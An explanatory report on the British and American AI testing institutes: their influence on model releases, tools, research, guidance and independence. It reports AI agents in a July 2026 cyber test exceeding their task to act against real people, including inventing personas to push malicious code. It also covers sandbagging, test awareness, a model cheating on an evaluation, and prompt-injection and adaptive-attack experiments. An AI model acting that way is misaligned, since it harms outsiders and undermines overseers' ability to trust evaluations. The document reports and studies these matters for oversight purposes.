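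Researchers at Amazon, not CAISI, had flagged a technique that got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique, and CAISI reviewed the new safeguards before the department lifted the controls 18 days later, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. CAISI therefore probably had some influence over when the model came back. Anthropic said the government had already let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

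OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best example of a delay before release. In late June the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House cleared the full release after technical testing and talks with the company's executives, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The public release was due on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began. It is unclear how much of the testing CAISI did, or whether the tests led OpenAI to change anything.

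OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disputed the order against it but had to comply. CAISI cannot block a release, but its parent department had taken two models offline two weeks before the White House called OpenAI, and OpenAI had good reason to take that into account.

Britain has no similar case. AISI could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had already decided to restrict it. The April results may have had more effect on defenders. AISI says the jump in hacking ability that month prompted international warnings to prepare, although Anthropic's own announcement would have alarmed security agencies anyway.

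Fixes are harder than delays to trace to government testing. Developers receive AISI's red-team findings, and their safeguards have improved, but they also use their own red teams and other outside testers. Unless the developer explains a particular fix, outsiders cannot tell whose warning led to it.

### When the test itself goes wrong

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent inside a "sandbox", a sealed-off computing environment. AISI said the agent identified the organisation running it and one of its operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. A model with this information could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

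Checking for this kind of behaviour takes time testers may not have. AISI has warned that faster releases pressure outside evaluators to skip the checks they need for a reliable result. The non-profit evaluator METR already had this problem when cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected its test of the model.

The most serious failure at AISI came in July 2026, when the cyber team was comparing two ranges in 122 runs across seven models. The team had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and show the most they could do. Both are common practice. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

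In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

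AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope, and nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the security team found the problem through general monitoring. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its targets were real.

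AISI stopped allowing internet access by default and said it would add live monitoring. It also built a new evaluation from the accident, which tests in simulation whether a model will attack public software projects without permission. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

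## What else do these bodies produce?

AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, the free software it wrote to run its own tests. AISI also funds outside scientists and publishes research and trend reports, while CAISI and NIST write guidance. AISI and CAISI both advise other parts of government in private.

### Software

AISI released Inspect, software for testing language models, in May 2024, six months after Sunak announced the institute. Testing teams need code to send a model questions, record its replies and mark them, and they often write that code from scratch. Inspect's documentation divides a test into three parts. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or marking instructions. The solver is the series of steps the model goes through to reach its answer, and the scorer marks the result.

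AISI's introductory example tests whether a model can keep track of what other people know. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The test prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and then has it criticise its own work. A second language model compares the reply with the expected answer, "pantry", because correct answers can vary in wording. The code is under 20 lines, and a tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing one command.

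This item is fairly easy because Hannah moved the sweater herself. A question about Noah, who did not see the move, would test whether the model understands that people can be wrong. Inspect makes tests easy to run and repeat, but the tester still has to write good questions.

The best evidence that Inspect is useful is that organisations that could have managed without it chose to use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new tests in Inspect, according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes to the code. AISI says that other government institutions use it too, but does not name them. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to the main code, and the companion library had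 over 200 ready-made tests.

That month AISI also released an Engineering Playbook, which explains how to build the systems around a test, such as secure places to run untrusted code and logs of every request to a developer's model. Five weeks later, AISI's own agents began acting against outsiders during the cyber test with open internet access. AISI described its security changes on 1 October and said more work remained, so teams following the June advice should also read the October update.

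AISI has released several smaller tools. One, optstop, stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough and puts the saved computing time toward less certain results. This could save a small institute a lot of money if it tests agents that use millions of tokens per attempt.

### Research

AISI does research that few companies would have a reason to do, such as its study of political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Five of the ten authors worked at AISI, some while also holding university posts. The team released the paper in July 2025, and *Science* published it that December.

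Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The study covered 707 political issues, so the results did not depend on one unusually easy or difficult subject.

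A conversation with a leading model typically moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest effect of the unmodified leading models, at 11.8 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also studied what made a model persuasive. Using personal information to tailor arguments to each voter, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average. Model size mattered more, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The later training that companies use to shape a model's behaviour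 therefore seems to have a larger effect than its size.

The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told models to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* warns that this does not mean false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that keeps producing facts may just run out of good ones.

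The findings suggest that a regulator worried about political manipulation should look at small models as well as the largest ones. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could try something similar.

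The effect this would have on an election is less certain. The participants were paid, though they could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average. Most voters may never choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy.

Other researchers have cited the AISI study, which is the first reference in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Citations are evidence that researchers use the study, but they don't show whether an election regulator or an AI company has changed anything because of it.

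### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published its first public account of how AI abilities had changed over two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then it had mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to do this spontaneously.

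The biology results are harder to interpret. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions, on which human experts scored 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher, which would be about 61%. In a separate study, non-experts used either a frontier model or the internet alone to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model. That is worrying, but the person would still have to carry out the protocol.

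Outsiders can't repeat most of this because AISI pools results from many models and withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean readers have to trust AISI's scoring. Outside research is a partial check. METR has found a similar rise in the length of tasks that models can complete, including in subjects AISI did not measure.

The report also went out of date quickly. By February, AISI had replaced its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks with a much shorter one. It will be hard to keep a yearly report current when changes come this fast.

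It is not yet clear whether the report will be yearly. A list of AISI publications running to late October 2026 includes newer results on particular subjects but no second edition. AISI has dropped a series before. The taskforce and institute published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, and the list includes none after that.

The press covered the Trends Report, including its findings on safeguards. There is less evidence that anyone has based a decision on it. The people in government who most needed the results had probably already seen them.

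### Grants

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

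The average is £450,000 a project if all the money goes to those 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and help from AISI's researchers.

The fund has recruited people who are unlikely to join the civil service. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economics professors at Yale and MIT, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) is studying models that behave differently when they detect a test. It has promised to release its measurement tools, which AISI could use in its own evaluations.

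*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), an early result, came out in September 2026, seven months after AISI announced the grants. The Alignment Project partly funded the work, which studied a method that trains a model on many documents about how it should behave before the usual training on examples. Developers hope the model will learn the principles and apply them in situations that the examples don't cover.

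The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One set of documents contained instructions to follow a charter of rules, even when a cheaper choice was available. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice also followed the charter, so the examples did not show whether the model should follow the charter or minimize cost. When the charter and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

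The team then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with cases where the correct answer put profit first. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having been trained on about 190 million tokens of documents about it. In ordinary conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

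This is a useful negative result, since a company relying on the method would need to be very careful about the rest of its training data. But the setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may do this kind of training differently. One paper is also little evidence about the other projects, many of which will take years.

In February, AISI said that applications for another round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. By August, AISI was saying on the project's web page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This makes it harder for university groups to plan around the fund.

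### Guidance and standards

NIST and CAISI publish mostly voluntary guidance, while formal standards come from specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An agency can write guidance itself, ask for comments and publish the result, whereas a standard usually requires companies, governments and independent experts to agree on a text under the standards body's rules. Companies can generally ignore either unless a law, regulator or contract requires them to comply. But a standard gives buyers and auditors agreed requirements to check against, and is easier to write into a contract than general guidance.

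CAISI's draft guidance on automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, recommends ways to make tests valid, explain them clearly and let others reproduce them. The public had until 31 March 2026 to comment. NIST says two related documents cover statistical methods for evaluations and the monitoring of AI systems after release.

CAISI has also begun work on AI agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they can send emails, change files and run software. It asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how to limit their access and monitor what they do, and received about 400 responses. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative covers security controls, ways for agents to identify themselves, and ways for different companies' agents to work together.

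Some of CAISI's own experiments support this work. It built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented files and tested whether hidden instructions could take control of an agent. It also wrote a program that tries many attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them to find better ones. CAISI concluded that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker can adapt in the same way. Evaluators can act on this finding by using attacks that adapt.

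In March 2026, CAISI still listed its guidelines on agent security as forthcoming. NIST was also trying to speed up formal standards through "zero drafts", early texts that its staff write and collect comments on before giving them to a standards body. It had published outlines of two, on testing AI systems and on documenting datasets and models, but not the full texts. The standards bodies can change or reject the drafts they receive.

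The responses to the agent inquiry show that the industry cares what CAISI says, perhaps because companies expect government buyers to follow its advice, but they don't show that companies will follow it themselves. There is better evidence that the guidance on evaluations has had an effect, as it seems to have influenced CAISI's foreign counterparts.

### The international network

Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India also have institutes but are not on the list.

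After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name avoids the word "safety", which the American government dislikes, and fairly describes what the members do together.

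In a joint exercise that AISI described in July 2025, the institutes worked on ways to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. They aimed to improve the tests themselves. Two institutes can get different results for the same agent if, for example, they give it different tools or stop it at different points. Governments need to rule out such causes before they conclude that one country's test found a danger that another's missed.

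The British and American institutes still test models together outside the network. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The partnership has continued despite a change of American president, the renaming of both institutes and the departure of several CAISI leaders.

The most substantial recent product of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can run and mark repeatedly without a person judging each answer, and begins with how to set a test's objectives and choose suitable evaluations. Its intended readers include independent testers who work for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and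 Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The network's members discussed further best practice in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

NIST (2026) said in February that the members' early agreement reflected CAISI's draft guidance. NIST has an interest in claiming influence, but CAISI did host the San Diego meeting and had recently published a draft on the same subject. If the account is right, the guidance influenced international agreement before it was final.

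After San Diego, AISI reported that members agreed evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how to do it. A bank's customer-service agent, for instance, includes a model, the bank's instructions, access to accounts and perhaps a filter on its replies. The complete system could leak a customer's details even if the model passed every test.

### Private advice

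These bodies also advise ministers and security agencies, and the public may never see that advice. CAISI set up the TRAINS taskforce partly to pass test results to agencies that could use them in national security work. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in spring 2026 it published some of their joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI. A hospital's security team can judge whether the published work helps them, which they can't do with a classified briefing about an attack on hospitals.

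There are occasional signs that ministers listen. While Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser, AISI's findings had a direct route to Downing Street. In October 2026 Narayan gave AISI new work on containing agents, and the same day AISI published its views on safer development practices. The directors' letter to Burnham the following month was also public. But ministers can ignore advice they asked for, or follow it without naming the source.

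The best advice may also leave the least public evidence. If AISI warns a minister about a weakness and the government fixes it quietly, outsiders see nothing, just as they would if AISI had missed the weakness.

### Speed, checks and survival

| Product | How soon it appears | What an outsider can check | What happens when ministers or staff change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspect took about six months | Almost everything, by running the code | Users can keep and change their copies |
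| Research papers | Often a year or more | Methods, and sometimes data and code | Published work remains, but follow-up studies may stop |
| Trends reports | The first took two years | The method in outline, but not the secret tasks | The series can easily end |
| Grants | 14 months from launch to an early paper | Awards at once, results much later | Current projects usually continue, but new rounds are uncertain |
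| Guidance | Months for a draft | The text, and whether others adopt it | A new government can rewrite it |
| Formal standards | Usually years | The text, and often whether a product complies | They depend less on any one government |
| Network guidance | 20 months from the network's founding | The text, but not the private discussions | Other members can continue if one leaves |
| Private advice | Hours or days | Very little | Much of it depends on personal trust |

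Private advice is the quickest of these outputs, and in an emergency it may be the only one that arrives in time. It is also easily lost, because a new minister may not trust the old minister's advisers, and departing officials take their contacts with them. Written briefings help if the next team can find them and has clearance to read them.

Inspect has the best chance of surviving without AISI. Its creator, JJ Allaire, has founded his own organisation, Meridian Labs, and METR and others depend on the code enough to help maintain it. They could continue that work if AISI closed. AISI's secret tests would be much harder to save, because nobody outside the institute has a copy.

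Guidance is more exposed to politics than software or published research. For example, the Trump administration's plan to remove several subjects from NIST's AI risk framework would change a document that companies already use. People can keep the old version after such a change, but it no longer has the government's support. A formal standard is harder to change, which is one reason for NIST to accept the slower process of developing one.

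Grants can outlast the officials who award them, because a professor at Yale keeps their job when a British minister resigns. But the government has to wait for the results, and some projects will fail. An institute that needs to know by next week whether a new model can attack a power station still has to employ people who can test it.

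## How independent are their findings from ministers and companies?

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to publish what it finds. Both belong to the executive, so British ministers and the US president's officials can withhold a result, as American officials reportedly did in 2026. Both institutes also rely on the companies they test for access to unreleased models and for many of their recruits.

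### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026, within about a week of signing Executive Order 14409, the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The article names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. The sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though copies of NIST's text survive on a press-release site.

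The White House did not explain the decision. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together, and praised Cairncross. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and complained that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

Objections came from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, and his office published a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), four days later. The letter was milder than the press release's title, because Budd asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would let them withhold anything useful to an attacker.

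In August five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process and asked for an unclassified account of how the government decides to restrict a model, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to six officials in six offices, which suggests they did not know who was in charge. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about CAISI. Khanna (2026) asked for specific reasons why officials had blocked the reports, removed the page about the agreements and, as the letter put it, ousted two directors.

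By then the White House was also getting more involved in running CAISI. In October it was planning to put three of the center's senior officials under Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, CNA reported. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two former officials who said in November that CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts probably describe the same change. If so, one of the people supervising CAISI is the official who reportedly stopped its reports. An informal arrangement is also hard for Congress to oversee, because the staff still officially answer to the Commerce Department.

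The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. That month Cairncross's office also refused to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

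### What has appeared since June

The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because several things have come out since the reported order:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | CAISI |
| 23 July | Hacking tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model | CAISI and AISI |
| October | DualChem chemistry scores for about 30 models | Scale AI, CAISI's partner |
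| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents | CAISI, the NSA and CISA |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives its user | CAISI |

CAISI therefore resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models within six weeks. It has also continued to publish guidance, some of it with the security agencies. The October document advises companies to use independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the November draft, which is open for comment until February. But the guidance only describes how to run tests, and outsiders still don't know what CAISI found in its own.

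The obvious gap is in reports on American models. In early December, NIST's list of AI news showed no assessment of any model after Kimi K3, but the list omits the GLM-5.2 report, so a later assessment may exist.

This gap predates the June order. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but the public had seen only a few of them. NIST's publication list from June includes joint British and American reports from 2024 on pre-release tests of American models, but the only evaluations of particular models it lists from after CAISI was renamed in 2025 are of DeepSeek's. Politics may be part of the reason, since Lutnick wanted CAISI to promote American technology. Another, simpler explanation is that CAISI can test an open Chinese model without its developer's help, whereas it usually sees unreleased American models under an agreement with the company.

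CAISI's assessments of Chinese models do not look like propaganda. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and rated its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. On AISI's short hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 was also four months behind. Readers can compare these results only because both institutes published them.

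Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had covered this. The full GLM-5.2 report, NIST (2026), gives its scope as capabilities, security and safeguards. The change may have begun before June, as the results CAISI published for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May were about ability and cost. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish such findings only "as appropriate", so officials can drop the subject without departing from the plan.

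### The case for secrecy

Some results should stay secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network would give attackers instructions, and it may reveal test questions that developers could then train their models to answer. A report on an unreleased model can also expose a company's secrets, and companies that expected this might stop volunteering their models.

These are good reasons to remove details from a report, or to delay it while defenders fix the weaknesses, but weaker reasons for a general halt to publication. Lutnick told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations", and NIST's page about the center still uses that phrase. Unclassified results need not be public, but officials should be able to explain why they withhold them.

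In July, CAISI and AISI also showed that they could describe a dangerous ability without teaching it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not block the attempts. On a set of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average. The report contains no working exploit. Kimi K3 was about to be released for anyone to download, and its developer could not have withdrawn it afterwards. A similar summary seems unlikely to be more dangerous for an American model that its developer can still fix or restrict.

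A more basic problem is that outsiders cannot check unpublished findings. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the booking may conclude that the agent did well and miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A minister who receives a one-line summary of a secret test cannot tell whether the tester examined the agent's steps or only the result.

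Officials can also leave a finding unpublished. In October 2024 NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a two-day exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, along with weaknesses in NIST's own guidance. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of Joe Biden's presidency but did not publish it after Trump took over, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), which attributed the decision to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. The motive is hard to prove. This case and the June order both involve withheld findings, and neither account alleges that anyone altered a test score.

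### Does it help to be near the president?

Some people welcomed CAISI's closer ties to the White House because they could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their view, since CAISI's distance from the president made it possible to ignore and did not protect its reports. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department forced them offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Yet the results apparently had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article attributes more influence to the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser.

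The president can withdraw this kind of influence, so a director who depends on access to the White House has a reason to bring welcome news, or at least to phrase bad news gently. The administration also has close ties to the industry, and Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that if officials treat model safety purely as a national security matter, they can justify secrecy more easily and pay less attention to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

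CAISI could have both influence and independence if the White House received its results first and the public received a version soon afterwards. The current arrangement provides for the White House to receive the results first, but not for the public to receive a version soon afterwards.

### What Britain publishes

AISI publishes much more about American models than CAISI does, including its hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview. It also published an account of its failed test in July 2026, including its staff's mistakes. Officials do not usually volunteer their mistakes, so this is fairly good evidence that AISI can publish embarrassing findings, at least about itself.

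It shares other work only with developers and security agencies. The developers publish some of these findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These documents are useful, but the developers write them, and readers cannot tell what they left out.

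AISI is legally part of the government, so its staff act on behalf of ministers, who could tell them not to publish. Outsiders can request information from the Cabinet Office under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts anything that came from GCHQ, along with other information that could harm national security or a company's commercial interests. As AISI works more closely with GCHQ, more of its work will fall under those exemptions.

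AISI's move to the centre of government has a similar effect to CAISI's. The prime minister's staff can get AISI's advice quickly, but they can also pressure it. Their office also runs the taskforce that promotes AI in public services. Most of AISI's published criticism has been of companies' models, which causes ministers little trouble. Its independence would be tested more if it found a serious fault in a chatbot that the taskforce had just persuaded hospitals to buy.

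### Dependence on the companies

A company that dislikes a government test can give the testers less time or access next time, or none. Testers may take this into account even if the company never threatens it. Someone at AISI deciding how bluntly to describe a weakness in a new model knows that the institute will want to test the company's next model too.

Companies have some reasons to stay in government testing. A good result from a government body is more convincing than one from their own tests, and a firm that withdrew after a bad result would attract attention. But they can also use private evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic have advocated. The Associated Press pointed out that companies can limit these evaluators' access and do without their services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing is for if the largest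 companies also choose their own testers.

In June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and responsibility, and it discussed preserving the center's power with administration officials, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's support may be sincere, since it has worked with CAISI since 2024 and thinks highly of its testing. It may also prefer a civilian body it knows to a security agency that might delay its releases.

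AISI also depends on companies for money, though to a lesser extent. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's fund for outside alignment research. The grants go to academics, so OpenAI is not paying AISI's testers, but losing such a large share of the fund would hurt AISI.

### Shares, old jobs and new jobs

American law is strictest about current financial interests. A federal official commits a crime by working personally on a matter that would directly affect the official's own investments, unless an exemption or waiver applies. One exemption covers small holdings of publicly traded shares, but it does not cover shares in a private AI company. An official who holds such shares must usually sell them or avoid working on the company's models. British civil service rules require officials to declare relevant investments and keep out of decisions that could affect their value. Officials who break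 these rules face discipline under them rather than prosecution.

American officials normally stand aside for a year from specific matters involving a former employer, unless their agency authorises them to take part. They must also stand aside from matters affecting a firm with which they are negotiating a job. This second rule works poorly with the short "tours of duty" that FedScoop reported Kratsios recommending to Congress. A tester on a two-year tour will probably spend the last few months looking for work, often at companies whose models are due to be tested. In a body of perhaps 40 people, a few such cases could leave nobody free to examine a particular model.

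An American tester who leaves government may join an AI company straight away but can never represent it to the government on a specific matter they worked on. Britain's business appointment rules can delay a move or attach conditions for up to two years. Testers from both countries take with them what they know about a rival's unreleased model, although they must still keep official information confidential.

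These rules cover the obvious cases, and political pressure settles some of the others. Matt Clifford, who designed Britain's AI strategy, resigned in September 2026 as chair of Aria, a public research funding agency, after an MP objected to his new role at Anthropic. The chair of a parliamentary committee said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford did not work for AISI, but his case involved two jobs at once, which is a much clearer conflict than a job someone has already left.

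### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns had left Anthropic before he became CAISI's director. The White House removed him within days because of that earlier job, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk cited.

Burns had a real conflict of interest. CAISI's director can see unreleased models from several competing companies, and OpenAI might reasonably worry about showing its plans to someone with many friends at Anthropic. Burns might also have been too lenient with Anthropic's models, or too harsh in order to prove his independence. Recusing himself from decisions about Anthropic would have removed a large part of his job, because its models are among the most important that CAISI tests.

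Even so, the gap would have been manageable, because a deputy could have handled Anthropic for a year and AISI's tests of the same models would have provided an outside check. His removal deprived CAISI of the kind of expertise it finds hardest to recruit, and a general ban on people with his background would deprive it of far more.

The administration does not seem to have applied such a rule generally. In July Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety, according to Transformer. The director's post is more prominent, which might justify a stricter standard. But the White House was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and some officials thought Burns was forced out because of it. An ethics rule protects a tester's independence only if it applies equally to former employees of all companies, whatever their relations with the president.

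### Remedies that other bodies have tried

Publication by default would reverse the present position by requiring officials to justify withholding a report. Britain already does something similar with far more sensitive material. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee publishes reports on the spy agencies and marks redactions with asterisks, so readers can see where something is missing. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can remove passages that would damage the agencies' work.

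The committee's experience also shows why publication needs a deadline. It sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. For AI models, a government could promise to publish a short summary within 30 days of a model's release and to explain any delay in writing. The developer could correct errors and ask for attack details to be removed, but would have no veto. AISI published its Mythos results within six days of the model's announcement, which suggests that 30 days is realistic.

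Reports to the legislature would allow outside scrutiny of results that are too dangerous to publish. Budd and Khanna both had to rely on newspapers to learn what had happened to CAISI's reports. A law could require the center to send its full evaluations to the relevant committees, classified where necessary, so that members could see whether a public summary was fair. They could not tell voters about the secret parts, however, and a committee led by the president's party might not want to challenge the administration.

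Fixed terms protect directors less than they appear to. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after the bureau published poor employment figures. The bureau's practice of publishing jobs figures on a pre-announced schedule has survived her dismissal. The chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts, has stronger protection, because the chancellor cannot dismiss the chair without the consent of a Commons committee.

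Arm's-length status would take the testers out of a minister's department. The American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so it could criticise the department. Like CAISI, it has no power to regulate. Its independence has limits, since Trump removed one of its members in 2025.

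There is a similar case for moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, because the department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning about an American product. Obernolte's bill to put the center into law calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another part of the department or into its own agency there. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the energy, defense or state departments instead. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, but CAISI would still answer to a cabinet secretary there.

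If AISI were fully independent of government, it might find it harder to get secrets from GCHQ or a meeting with the prime minister, and it would still need the companies' permission to test their models. A less disruptive option would be to follow the example of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is part of the Department for Transport but has a legal duty to publish its investigation reports, including those that are awkward for the department. Parliament could give AISI a similar duty, with exceptions for attack details and company secrets, while keeping it in the Cabinet Office.

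## How can technical work be told apart from statements?

Outsiders can check or use technical work, while a statement describes what officials think or plan to do. Institutes produce both. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems admit what they are when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. About three weeks later it published a joint British and German statement on working together to make advanced AI safe. The partnership may lead to useful research, but the statement itself contains no information about any model.

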